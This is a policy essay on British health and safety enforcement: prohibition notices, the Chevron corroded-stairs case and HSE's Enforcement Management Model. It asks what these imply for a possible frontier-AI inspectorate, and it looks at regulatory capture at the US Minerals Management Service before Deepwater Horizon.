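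People can be hurt while a duty holder appeals against enforcement action. Cambridgeshire County Council ran a guided busway, a concrete track that carries fast-moving buses beside paths for walkers and cyclists. According to Mondaq's *2025's Five Most Important UK Health & Safety Prosecutions*, three people died there over ten years and at least two others were seriously injured. The council had not provided adequate lighting at crossings, proper speed limits or a barrier between the buses and everyone else, and it did not carry out a risk assessment until 2016, the year after one of the deaths. When HSE took enforcement action, the council appealed instead of dealing with the risks, and more people were killed or seriously injured before the dispute ended. In 2025 the council pleaded guilty to breaching its duty to the public and paid a £6m fine.

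### Prohibition notices

To issue a prohibition notice under section 22, an inspector need only be "of the opinion" that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The notice states that opinion, identifies the source of the risk and forbids the activity until someone has remedied it. It can cover an activity that has not started but is likely to. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), which also reproduces the relevant parts of the Act.

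An inspector can issue a prohibition notice because of the danger, without showing that anyone has broken the law. If a storm loosens a sound scaffold overnight, the builder may have done everything reasonably practicable, but people could still die if they climb it in the morning. If the inspector had to establish fault first, the scaffold would stay in use during the inquiry. If the inspector thinks the builder broke a safety law, the notice must say which one and why.

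A prohibition notice works much faster than an improvement notice. It can take effect as soon as the inspector serves it, and disobeying it is a crime. An appeal suspends it only if the company asks the tribunal for a suspension and the tribunal agrees. A company can gain time by appealing an improvement notice, but a company under a prohibition notice wants its appeal heard as soon as possible.

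Inspectors have recently used these notices beyond machinery and building sites. In July 2026 HSE served its first prohibition notice on an occupational health provider, a company that checks other firms' workers for early signs of illness. Bridges, in *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*, reports that the provider's staff were unqualified, poorly trained and unsupervised, and that HSE believed their inadequate checks exposed workers to "serious and irreversible harm". A worker with damaged lungs, for example, might be told they were healthy and return to dusty work. Harm caused by wrong information is closer to the kind of harm software can do than an injury from a loose scaffold is.

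A prohibition notice requires a risk of serious personal injury. A threat to data, money or property would not justify one, however large the loss, unless it also created such a risk. SB 53, by contrast, also covers very large property losses.

### Prosecution and the burden of proof

HSE can also prosecute, whether or not it has served a notice first. Inspectors used to decide whom to prosecute. In 2022 HSE gave that decision to its own lawyers, according to HMCPSI, the official inspectorate of public prosecutors in England and Wales. HMCPSI examined the new arrangement in 2025 and found that HSE was prosecuting the right people and companies. In Scotland, the Act gives HSE's inspectors no right to prosecute, and the public prosecutor decides.

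The general duties put an unusual burden on the accused. The prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company exposed its workers or the public to a material risk. Section 40 then requires the company to show, but only as more likely than not, that nothing further was reasonably practicable.

The practical argument for this is that the company knows which precautions it considered, what they would have cost and why it rejected them, while an outsider would have to reconstruct this from its files. The argument is stronger for a frontier developer, which may be the only party that has seen how its unreleased model behaves. The objection is that someone may be convicted of a crime because they could not prove an engineering point on which experts disagree.

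Prosecution is the slowest of these tools because it requires an investigation and then a trial. HSE aims to finish 80% of its investigations into deaths within 12 months of taking the lead in them. In 2025/26 it did so in 80 out of 96, or 83%, according to provisional figures from HSE (2026). The figure for investigations into other incidents was 95%.

### The corroded stairs in the Chevron case

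In April 2013 an HSE inspector, Mr Conner, and three colleagues with relevant specialist knowledge visited the Captain, a floating oil production vessel that Chevron operated in the North Sea. Compass Chambers' *HM Inspector of Health & Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018) describes the inspection as routine. People reached the vessel mainly by helicopter, and the team looked closely at the stairs and walkways up to the helicopter deck. The steel was corroded, and one inspector damaged a panel by hitting it with a fire axe to find out how far the corrosion had gone. The team concluded that someone could fall through, and Conner served a prohibition notice stating that the weakened metal "compromises safe evacuation".

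Chevron appealed in May. In July it arranged for a laboratory to test the metalwork, and an expert reported the results in March 2014. Nobody had been in danger of falling through. Every piece passed the British Standard strength test except the panel that the inspector had struck with the axe, and that panel might well have passed too if he had not hit it.

The employment tribunal took the laboratory results into account, found that there had been no risk of serious injury, and cancelled the notice. In case a higher court disagreed with that approach, the tribunal added that it would have upheld the notice with some changes if it had considered only what the inspector knew or should have known in April 2013.

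The inspector challenged this up to the Supreme Court. His argument was respectable, because in 2015 the Court of Appeal in England had ruled, in a case involving the company Rotary Yorkshire, that a tribunal should look only at the facts available when the inspector acted. Lord Justice Laws reasoned that section 22 exists for possible emergencies, and that an inspector may be right to act on a danger that later turns out not to exist. Cancelling the notice would then seem to criticise the inspector for doing his duty. HSE's side added that allowing later evidence would make appeals slower and more expensive.

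In February 2018 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this view. Lady Black, who gave the judgment, held that the inspector's opinion brings a notice into existence, but that the company appeals against the notice, not the opinion. The tribunal must therefore decide what the risk was on the day of the notice. It can use any relevant evidence, including evidence that nobody had at the time.

She was also concerned about how the narrower rule would affect the company. An inspector cannot withdraw a prohibition notice that took effect immediately, even if the company's evidence fully convinces him, so the company can remove it only by appealing. If tribunals had to ignore new evidence, a company could remain under threat of prosecution over a danger that never existed, or have to pay for repairs it did not need. HSE also publishes its notices in a database. Companies can lose contracts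 as a result, and wanting to stay out of the database is a very common reason for appealing.

Gunnyeon (2018), in *HSE appeals*, an article for Scottish lawyers, says that before the ruling notices had been hard to overturn, even where a company could show that its practices were safe. The ruling therefore weakened HSE's position in long disputes, but had little effect on its power on the day of an inspection. Lady Black wrote that inspectors often have to decide urgently without full information, that a later reversal is no criticism of them, and that they might even feel "less inhibited" about serving a notice when they know a tribunal can correct it. A company that ignores a notice commits a crime even if the tribunal later cancels it.

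An inspector's honest opinion is enough to stop the work at once, but whether the order then stands depends on the facts. This arrangement suits a technology that nobody fully understands, because an inspector who had to be certain before acting would usually act too late.

Acting this quickly means some orders will be wrong. In the Chevron case, four inspectors, three of them specialists, misjudged corroded steel. Engineers understand corroded steel far better than frontier models, so an AI inspectorate should expect to make more mistakes than HSE. The companies it stopped would bear the cost until a tribunal overturned the order. Chevron's expert report came eleven months after the notice, and the final judgment came almost five years after it.

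Later testing would be less useful for AI than it was in Chevron, where the laboratory could test the same steel that the inspectors had seen. A developer might retrain its model or change its safeguards within weeks, and a test of the new version would reveal little about the risk on the day of the notice. An inspector would need to make the developer keep an exact copy of the model and safeguards as they were that day.

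The tribunal could also overrule the inspectorate on the engineering. It has to give due weight to an inspector's expertise, but it forms its own view of the facts, and here it preferred the company's expert. It can appoint assessors to advise it, in addition to hearing the two sides' witnesses.

### Whether enforcement has thinned

HSE's activity rose in 2025/26 but remains below earlier levels. HSE carried out 14,927 proactive inspections, according to its provisional figures, up from about 13,200 the year before. Bridges reports over 4,800 notices, up from 4,400, and 265 completed prosecutions, with fines of over £34m. Gordons LLP reports 250 prosecutions and an 88% conviction rate, down from 96%.

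HSE's record looks worse over a longer period. It completed 361 prosecutions in 2018/19 and 216 in 2022/23, a fall of 40%, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year*. It made 16,800 proactive inspections in 2022/23, more than in either of the later years cited above. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says HSE issued about 7,000 notices in 2023/24, so the 2024/25 total was more than a third lower.

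Hazards, a campaigning magazine, sees this as a retreat from enforcement. HSE says it targets inspections at the sectors that concern it most or where it expects to have the greatest effect. Fewer visits could prevent as much harm if HSE chooses them well.

The fall in deaths at work is some evidence that HSE is effective. Nisbet (2026), in *Safer, Not Necessarily Safe*, reports that 126 workers were killed in 2025/26, the lowest annual total on record outside the pandemic years, compared with 217 twenty years earlier and 495 in 1981. But Britain has also lost much of its heavy industry since 1981, and the death count is a poor measure of diseases that take decades to appear. Nisbet points out that most of the deaths came from familiar dangers such as falls and moving vehicles, for which good precautions have long existed, but the figures don't show whether more inspections would have saved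 some of those people.

In HSE's survey of duty holders, 97% said the inspector had given practical advice that would improve safety. This may mean that inspectors know their subject or that they are lenient, and a survey of the people they inspect is not enough to tell which.

The inspection total excludes HSE's separate programme for major hazards such as chemical plants and offshore installations, the part of its work most like the oversight of frontier AI. Operators of these sites submit safety reports explaining how they control the danger. HSE assesses the reports, whereas no Californian official assesses an AI developer's framework in this way. HSE completed 158 of the 186 assessments due in 2025/26 on time.

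### What Britain has for AI developers

Britain has people who can test frontier models, but they work outside HSE and do not have an inspector's powers. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release, by agreement with the developers. It appears to have no statutory power to demand a model, enter a developer's offices or order anyone to delay a release. If its testers found something alarming, they could tell the developer and warn ministers, but the developer could lawfully continue unless another law prevented it.

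Unlike the institute, HSE can stop dangerous work through its inspectors, but it does not specialise in testing frontier models. Section 20 of the 1974 Act lets an inspector bring anyone HSE has authorised, so in theory a tester from the institute could join an inspection. This would cover only work within the scope of the Act, which would largely exclude models trained and run abroad.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single AI regulator. Its recommendations do not bind the government. The committee was concerned with severe risks to human rights, which include more than accidents or catastrophes, so a regulator built to its design might spend much of its time on matters such as privacy and discrimination. Whether the regulator could also judge the safety of a frontier model would depend on whom it hired and whether the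 bill gave it powers like those to inspect and issue notices in sections 20 to 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

Britain has a precedent for giving one dangerous technology its own enforcer. Since 2014 the Office for Nuclear Regulation, a specialist body, has enforced the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* on nuclear sites in place of HSE. Parliament made this change in the Energy Act 2013 and kept the 1974 Act's general duties.

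## The Enforcement Management Model: how British inspectors are kept consistent

Two inspectors may judge the same risk differently, so a British company's treatment could depend on which one visits. HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* is meant to prevent this. It sets out seven steps for deciding how to respond to what an inspector finds on a visit. Managers use the same steps to check inspectors' decisions, and new inspectors use them to learn the job. The latest version, 3.2, dates from 2014, according to HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* drafting guide, updated in 2022.

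### Measuring the risk gap

An inspector starts by deciding which problems deserve attention. HSE calls each of these a "priority for action", and a single priority may have several parts. If forklift trucks are driving too close to people on foot, for example, the inspector may have to separately consider the drivers' training, the lighting and the lack of a barrier.

The inspector then deals with any risk of serious personal injury before anything else, meaning an injury that could kill or permanently disable someone, or send them straight to hospital. The inspector can serve a prohibition notice, or seize a dangerous object and make it safe under section 25 of the 1974 Act. Once the danger is under control, the inspector reviews the case to decide whether the company should also receive an improvement notice or be prosecuted.

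For everything else, the inspector compares the actual risk they find with the benchmark risk, which is the risk that would remain if the company did everything the law requires. The difference is the risk gap. The law tolerates some risk in most work, so the benchmark can be above zero, and a company can run a dangerous business with no risk gap. In that case, no enforcement action should be necessary, according to HSE's *Enforcement decision*, a set of answers to inspectors' questions about the model.

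Inspectors normally describe both risks in words, by consequence and likelihood, rather than calculating them. The consequence is serious, significant (an injury that keeps someone from their normal work for more than three days) or minor. The likelihood is probable, possible, remote or negligible. The rating depends on the harm that could have happened, so a roofer who falls from an unguarded edge and lands unhurt in a pile of sand faced the same actual risk as one who dies.

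A precaution can reduce either the likelihood of harm or its severity. HSE gives the example of builders laying a concrete floor at a height where they cannot fit guard rails. Nets or airbags underneath would not make a fall less likely, but would probably limit the harm to a minor injury. The actual risk without them is therefore a possible serious injury, and the benchmark is a possible minor one.

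The inspector looks up the two risks in a table, with the actual risk down the side and the benchmark along the bottom. Each cell rates the gap between them as extreme, substantial, moderate or nominal. HSE has one table for accidents that would hurt one person or a few, and another for accidents that could hurt many, such as a major incident that endangers people outside the site. In HSE's simplest example, a lathe has an unguarded rotating bar, which will probably cause a serious injury. A proper guard would remove any chance of touching the bar, so the gap is extreme.

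### From the gap to a notice

The inspector must also consider how easily the company could have found out what the law required. HSE treats breaching a well-known rule more severely than failing to work out something obscure, and it divides standards into three classes on this basis.

A defined standard is a minimum set out in an Act, regulations or an approved code of practice. An established standard comes from a published or commonly known source that shows how to meet a broader duty. HSE's *Enforcement guidance framework* gives the regulations on edge protection for high platforms as an example of a defined standard, and a European standard for guarding a particular machine as an example of an established one. An interpretative standard is one that HSE's specialists have not generally published, or that an inspector works out from first principles.

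The gap and the standard together give the "initial enforcement expectation", which is the action HSE would expect before considering the particular company.

| Risk gap | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
| Substantial | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
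| Moderate | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
| Nominal | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

Where the table mentions prosecution, HSE would normally prosecute if the case also passes the usual tests of evidence and public interest.

Some duties, such as reporting accidents, do not control risk directly. For these, the inspector considers how completely the company failed to comply and does not measure a risk gap. A company that reports no accidents, or only the worst ones, can expect an improvement notice. HSE does not usually prosecute such failures unless something else makes the case worse.

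The inspector then asks whether the company has had similar accidents or broke the law to save money, whether inspectors have already acted on the same issue, and how badly anyone was hurt. The answers usually confirm the expected action or move it by one level, for example from an improvement notice down to a letter, or up to a notice plus a prosecution.

The inspector then weighs wider considerations, including whether the action would protect vulnerable people, such as children and patients, and deter other companies. If the gap is moderate or nominal and strict enforcement would close the workplace, the inspector can take the lost jobs into account. HSE tells inspectors to consider what the public expects, for example after a fatal accident, but not to let this decide the outcome, because the public does not have all the facts. An elected attorney general would probably not be given the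 same instruction.

Finally, the inspector checks that the action deals with the most serious risks and their underlying causes, and that the evidence will support it. An inspector who departs from the model's result should record why and, if the case began with an investigation, discuss it with a line manager. After deaths and major incidents, and whenever HSE prosecutes, the inspector fills in a form and the line manager signs it, stating whether they agree. Inspectors apply the model to all their decisions but formally record only some of them, as HSE explains. (Its explanation still refers to the Health and Safety Commission, which merged with HSE in 2008, so details of the procedure may have changed.)

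### A worked example with a cherry picker

HSE's *Preventing falls from mobile elevating work platforms (MEWPS) and selection and use*, 2004 guidance for inspectors, includes cases that show how the steps combine. A mobile elevating work platform, or cherry picker, lifts a worker in a basket on a mechanical arm. Suppose a worker is using one on a site where vehicles pass close by and there is no barrier.

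A vehicle could hit the machine, so the actual risk is a possible serious injury. The benchmark is a remote likelihood, which the site would reach by keeping vehicles and the platform apart. The gap between possible and remote is moderate. Regulations require safe traffic routes, so the standard is defined and the expected action is an improvement notice.

If no regulation or published guidance dealt with traffic on sites, the inspector would have to work out from first principles that this site needed a barrier. The standard would then be interpretative, and the same moderate gap would lead only to a letter, even though the worker in the basket would be in just as much danger.

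The company's record could also change the result. If inspectors had already warned the company about its traffic and it had left out the barriers to save money, the inspector might recommend prosecution as well as serving the notice. A company with a good record and a well-run site might get a letter instead.

The inspector might also see drivers speeding past the platform. HSE lists this among the situations that require immediate action, so the inspector would consider a prohibition notice before measuring any gap.

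A second case in the guidance shows how much depends on the benchmark. An inspector finds a cherry picker with no visible defects and no evidence of a thorough examination in the last six months. The actual risk is again a possible serious injury, but this time the benchmark is negligible, so the gap is extreme. Under the current model, an inspector who finds an extreme gap against a defined standard should consider prosecution. This company is therefore closer to prosecution than the one that lets vehicles drive past a worker in the air, although HSE rates the actual risk the same in both cases.

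HSE based this guidance on the model as it stood in December 2003. Ministers have since replaced some of the regulations the guidance cites, but inspectors still reason in the same way.

### Whether inspectors agree in practice

The published evidence that the model makes inspectors consistent is thin. The best test would be to give many inspectors the same case and compare their answers. Research for the Food Standards Agency came closer to this in food hygiene, where council officers inspect kitchens. One study examined whether officers with more confidence in their own judgement assessed catering premises differently. Another used a national database to look for differences between councils in how much they enforced and how their officers scored food businesses' management. Similar studies of safety inspectors could show how often two of them rate the same unguarded edge differently.

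HSE has paid for research on its enforcement policy and the model. HSE's *Evaluation of EPS and enforcement action* summarises a study of how enforcement influences the way companies manage safety. The researchers surveyed inspectors and companies, including companies that had received notices or faced prosecution, and then held focus groups with workers and discussions with victims' representatives. The study was not designed to test whether inspectors are consistent, and companies might respond well to enforcement even if inspectors applied it unevenly.

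Another HSE-funded study found that duty holders were concerned about "variability and consistency" in their dealings with inspectors. The researchers warned that these concerns would grow if field staff continued to disagree about the value of one of HSE's inspection methods. The concerns are a reason to investigate, but they are not strong evidence of inconsistency, because a company knows how its own inspector behaved but seldom knows the details of a rival's case.

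A favourable review by the official inspectorate of prosecutors provides better evidence about prosecutions, but it does not cover notices, which are far more numerous.

Enforcement may differ more between HSE and local councils than among HSE's own inspectors. Councils enforce the 1974 Act in many shops, offices and leisure businesses. According to the all-party parliamentary group (APPG, 2018) that examined their safety work, the number of council safety inspectors fell by 47%, from the equivalent of 1,020 full-time staff in 2010 to 543 in 2017, although the counting method changed slightly. The cuts were uneven, and safety enforcement often lost more than visible services such as schools. Some councils also wrongly recorded visits made for other purposes as safety inspections, so real inspections may have fallen more than the statistics show. Sharing a model does little to make enforcement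 consistent if one council inspects a shop and the council in the next town never visits a similar one.

HSE has tried to make the councils' inspections more consistent. Professor Ragnar Löfstedt, who reviewed safety law for the government, recommended that HSE do more to direct them. HSE then drew up a national code to concentrate inspections on the most serious risks, as Local Government Lawyer reported. Under the code, HSE gives councils specialist advice, support for reviewing one another's work, and a list of high-risk activities to target. Each council remains responsible for the competence of its own staff.

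### Structured discretion and its limits

There are still good reasons to think the model narrows differences between inspectors. Two inspectors who disagree about a case can use it to find the source of their disagreement, such as whether an injury is probable or only possible, or which standard applies. A manager can settle a question like that more easily than a general dispute about how strict to be. The model also makes favouritism harder, because an inspector who finds an extreme gap and lets the company off with an informal word should have to write down why. Outsiders can also use the model to challenge particular decisions. HSE expected this when it made the model public, and its *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* (2002) advised staff on how to respond.

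The main objection is that the model moves the judgement into the inputs, where it is harder to see. The tables are mechanical, but an inspector decides what to look up in them. HSE accepts that likelihood "can be a subjective assessment". In its *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* guidance on health risks, HSE asks inspectors for a "best estimate" because, it says, health hazards vary too much to define likelihood more precisely. HSE also acknowledges that some users struggle to decide which standard applies, a choice that can reduce the outcome from a notice to a letter.

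Even choosing which table to use takes judgement. In HSE's example of a vehicle lift without a current certificate of examination, the inspector may treat the missing certificate as an administrative matter if the lift is in good order and has a long history of certificates. If the lift is plainly in poor condition, the missing certificate is more likely to count as a risk. Yet under HSE's guidance on cherry pickers, a machine that nobody has examined recently presents an extreme risk gap even if it has no visible defects. Two conscientious inspectors could therefore treat similar machines quite differently and both cite HSE's guidance.

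An inspector could also choose an enforcement action first and then pick inputs to justify it. HSE forbids this, but a manager would struggle to detect it because the completed form would look much the same. Outsiders cannot check the forms because HSE regards them as legally privileged and does not disclose them.

The model probably works best for common hazards, where HSE has described typical cases in detail. For example, HSE rates the risk to people working right beside an unfenced excavation two metres deep as a probable serious injury, which leaves an inspector little to decide. For hazards without such guidance, inspectors use the same terms but may still disagree about how to rate the risk.

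HSE does not want complete uniformity. Its page for businesses, *The Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, describes the model as a guide and not a strict set of rules. Inspectors can also agree and still be wrong. The team in the Chevron case agreed that the corroded stairs were dangerous, but the tribunal decided that they were not.

### The missing benchmarks for frontier AI

To use the model, an inspector needs a benchmark for acceptable risk and a standard that describes how to meet it, but frontier AI has no settled version of either.

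A benchmark consists of a consequence and a likelihood. California's SB 53 sets out the consequence in its definition of catastrophic risk, but does not state how unlikely a developer must make such a catastrophe. An inspector would have to decide whether "remote" was good enough for an event that could kill thousands. HSE puts no number on the word, so one inspector might take it to mean one chance in a hundred and another might take it to mean one in a million.

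Britain's Office of Rail Regulation faced a similar problem. Its supplement to HSE's model (ORR, 2013) includes separate guidance on setting the benchmark for catastrophic risks to the public, meaning accidents that could kill many people. Regulators can estimate these risks from the railways' long history of crashes, but frontier models have no comparable record.

HSE's method for health risks could mislead an AI inspector. It asks inspectors to consider the most credible outcome of an exposure, and explicitly not the worst case. This is sensible for a dust that many workers breathe and whose usual effects doctors know. But the main fear about frontier models is a disaster that most releases will not cause, so an inspector who considered only the most credible outcome might record no serious harm.

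Inspectors can manage with incomplete benchmarks, as they do for chemicals. HSE concedes in its *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* guidance on hazardous substances that it cannot set benchmarks in advance for every situation. Its inspectors can still consult legal exposure limits, manufacturers' safety data sheets and toxicology specialists. An AI inspector would have far less to consult.

The American frontier laws contain defined standards, but mostly about documents and deadlines. A developer that reports an incident after five days has clearly missed a 72-hour limit. In HSE's terms this is an administrative failure, with no risk gap to measure. For the safeguards themselves, SB 53 relies on each developer's own framework, and OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. HSE's nearest equivalent is permissioning, used in some high-hazard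 industries, where inspectors take the benchmark from the conditions of a permission that HSE itself has granted.

The working groups under California's SB 813 may eventually produce common standards, though that scheme is voluntary for developers. The Illinois audits will not produce common standards, because they measure each developer against its own plan.

Until someone publishes standards for safeguards, an inspector using HSE's model would usually have to treat the standards as interpretative. Even an extreme gap would then not normally lead to prosecution, and a substantial gap would lead only to a letter. This leniency is reasonable, since it seems wrong to punish a company for missing a standard that nobody had written, but it also gives developers a reason to resist new standards. A prohibition notice depends less on published standards because it does not require a breach.

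An AI inspectorate could write its own benchmarks, as HSE did. HSE set the exposure ranges its inspectors use for health hazards through debates among its specialists, medical inspectors and policy staff, and drew on agreements with people outside the agency. Even where data are poor or non-existent, HSE expects anyone writing its guidance to explain how they estimate a risk. The same rule would suit AI, but the estimates would need frequent revision because frontier developers release new models every few months. HSE, by contrast, has had the same version of its Enforcement Management Model since 2014. Two inspectors who judged similar AI models six months apart might reach different results because the benchmark had changed in between.

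## Deepwater Horizon: a specialist regulator too close to its industry

HSE's procedures depend on inspectors who want to find the danger. The best-known case of a specialist inspectorate that grew too close to the companies it oversaw is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the part of the US Interior Department that regulated offshore drilling. It had engineers who approved drilling permits and inspectors who could shut down a platform on the spot. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico had a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas. The explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil* (2026).

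Regulatory capture takes several forms. A regulator has a material interest if it or its staff gain when the industry does well, through gifts or money the agency collects. The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between the regulator and the companies, which gives inspectors who hope for an industry job a reason to go easy on a future employer. The least visible form is dependence on the industry's knowledge and outlook. A regulator that learns its subject from the companies may come to judge risks as they do, even if nobody takes a bribe or wants a job. These problems need different remedies, since banning gifts won't help an inspector understand the equipment.

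### Revenue, gifts and jobs

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a material interest in drilling from the start. President Reagan's Interior Secretary, James Watt, created it in 1982 to expand offshore drilling, and it also collected the lease payments and royalties (Grossman, 2011). After the disaster, President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate, and it published *Deep Water* (2011). Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's view that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling".

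Inspectors received none of this money, but targets were one way the incentive reached staff. *A New Horizon* (2010), a review by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, reports that the managers who oversaw drilling plans were assessed partly on whether they met leasing deadlines. A manager told one environmental scientist that his finding of a significant impact would delay a lease sale, and that if he did not change it, someone else would. Such a finding could delay a sale by up to two years. These accounts come from staff interviews and concern environmental reviews, not well design, but they show how an agency's interest in leasing can distort its experts' advice.

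Some staff also took gifts. Between 2004 and 2006 Donald Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans, accepted hunting and fishing trips, meals and other gifts worth about $6,678 from Rowan, a drilling contractor. He then improperly issued a letter, apparently at Rowan's request, that seemed integral to the company's $90m insurance claim for lost rigs. MMS dismissed him in January 2007, and he later pleaded guilty to making a false statement and received a year's probation. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) sets out his case and describes a culture of gifts at the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. One inspector there wrote in an email that he took gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway", but he denied that any gift had affected his work. Staff at the office took far fewer gifts after Howard was dismissed,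 three years before the blowout.

A more notorious report, from 2008, described MMS employees who steered contracts to favoured clients and had sex and used drugs with energy company employees. The scandal centred on a programme that sold oil the government accepted instead of cash royalties. The findings were damning about the agency's ethics, but the MMS employees involved did not inspect rigs.

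People moved between MMS and the industry in both directions. MMS tended to recruit inspectors who had already worked in the industry, and many of them had known the people they inspected since childhood. In June and July 2008, one inspector checked four platforms run by Island Operating Company while he was negotiating a job there, and he recorded no violations. He had recorded 16 violations in 47 earlier inspections of the company's platforms. Even if each of those violations came from a separate visit, four clean visits in a row would happen by chance about one time in five, so the figures do not show that he was lenient. He still had a clear conflict of interest, and nothing at MMS stopped him from making the visits. Federal prosecutors declined the case.

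Senior officials also moved into the industry. Randall Luthi directed MMS from July 2007 to January 2009. When the commission published its report two years later, he responded as president of the National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel*.

### Inspectors who depended on the companies

MMS had 55 inspectors for more than 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf, or about one for every 55 facilities, compared with about one for every five on the Pacific coast. The agency had no formal training or certification for inspectors. In a survey by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, only 39% of inspectors thought they had received enough training. Some relied on company staff to explain the technology they were inspecting. One inspector who took another bureau's certification course in 2008 reported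 learning more in that year than in nine years at MMS.

British inspectors can turn up without warning. In the 2009 financial year, fewer than 3% of inspections in the Gulf were unannounced, compared with 92% in the Pacific region. The Gulf figure was low partly because of Coast Guard security rules and because helicopters had to call ahead. Some operators stopped work while an inspector was on the platform, so that inspectors had no work to observe.

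MMS had the power to act as quickly as HSE. If faulty equipment posed an immediate danger, an inspector could order the company to shut down that equipment, or the whole facility, until it reported that it had fixed the fault. But inspectors seldom shut down whole facilities. Of the 2,298 violations they recorded in 2009, 1,030 were eligible for a facility shutdown and 121 led to one. A shutdown may have been excessive in many of the other eligible cases, but some inspectors also said that managers sided with companies that disputed a violation. Platform workers also put pressure on inspectors, with remarks such as "there goes my bonus".

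Fines did little to make up for this. The maximum was $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators spent between $500,000 and $1m a day running a facility. MMS collected $919,000 in civil penalties in 2009, less than a larger facility would lose in a one-day shutdown. Penalty cases took 13 months on average.

Some of these problems have causes other than capture. Congress sets an agency's budget, so a shortage of inspectors may reflect a lack of money. Just over half the inspectors surveyed thought the inspection programme worked well, and the inspector general's team described the staff as dedicated. But a tight budget does not explain managers who took the company's side.

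### Rules left to the industry

MMS also let companies depart from its rules. The Gulf region approved 3,370 permits to drill from 2005 onwards, and a fifth of them included at least one exception. The inspector general's team found that engineers had approved some exceptions without the justification the regulations required. Several involved blind shear rams, the blades in a blowout preventer that cut the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency. These exceptions let operators test the rams every 14 days instead of every 7. The team could not tell whether the longer interval was as safe.

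Some operators looked for a lenient engineer. During the drilling moratorium that followed the blowout, one operator asked the New Orleans office for an exception and was told to wait. The operator then got approval from the Houma office. When the New Orleans office found out, it refused again, but the operator went ahead, and the agency shut down the facility the next day. MMS had no standard process for reviewing such requests. HSE's Enforcement Management Model would at least have given the two offices a common procedure.

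Where MMS had no detailed rule, companies followed their own standards or those of the American Petroleum Institute, which both writes technical standards for the oil industry and lobbies for it. HSE also relies on industry good practice, but its specialists evaluate a practice before inspectors enforce it, whereas an agency that cannot evaluate practices itself has to rely on the industry's judgment.

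MMS deferred to the industry most clearly on safety management. In 1991 it raised the idea of requiring each operator to have a plan for identifying hazards, controlling changes to equipment and auditing its own work. The American Petroleum Institute published a voluntary version in 1993, and MMS left it voluntary. In 2009 the agency proposed to make parts of such a plan compulsory, and BP and other companies objected. The final rule came in October 2010, six months after the blowout.

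### What the evidence ties to the blowout

According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the commission concluded that the blowout was preventable and that its immediate causes were mistakes by BP, the cement contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean. The commission also found regulatory failures, two of which relate directly to the accident.

The first concerns the negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in through the cement. The crew at Macondo misread this test, which contributed greatly to the blowout. MMS did not require the test or have a protocol for it, according to the commission's report, excerpted in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). MMS also had no detailed requirements for testing the cement that stabilises a well.

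The crew did carry out the test, so a rule requiring it could have prevented the disaster only if it also defined a pass and a fail. To write such a rule, MMS would have needed engineers who knew enough about deepwater wells to specify the test without leaving it to the companies. MMS's dependence on the industry's knowledge is the third form of capture, and it has the strongest link to the 11 deaths.

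The link to the other forms is much weaker. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's report on gifts does not connect any gift to BP's well. More inspectors might not have helped either. The informal practice in the Gulf was to inspect a drilling rig once a month, so an inspector would have had to be aboard on the right day to see the crew misread the test. The commission did not blame MMS alone for the gaps in regulation.

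### Britain's answer after Piper Alpha

Britain had faced a similar problem two decades earlier. In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. The Department of Energy was responsible for getting the oil out and also regulated offshore safety. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the department's inspections too superficial to test how the operator managed safety. On his recommendation, HSE took over in 1991.

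This made a body with no oil to lease and no production targets responsible for offshore safety. Operators also had to submit a safety case, a document showing that they had identified and controlled the major hazards, and HSE had to accept it before an installation could operate. Because Britain changed the regulator and the rules at almost the same time, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to safety afterwards.

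The inspectors still needed the industry's knowledge after they were moved, since HSE had to find people who understood oil platforms. But they were not deferential. In 2013, one team was too strict with Chevron, stopping people from using its corroded stairs because the team thought the steel was weaker than it was.

### The American split and its reversal

The Obama administration began to break up MMS within a month of the blowout. It gave revenue collection to a new office under a different assistant secretary, as the Interior Department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* explains. By late 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement handled safety. According to Petroleum News, the commission had recommended a similar separation and an industry safety body modelled on the one American nuclear operators set up after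 Three Mile Island.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. But in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026), Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, said the split had helped by putting a safety official in the department's regular leadership meetings. Previously, he said, safety had come up mostly after accidents.

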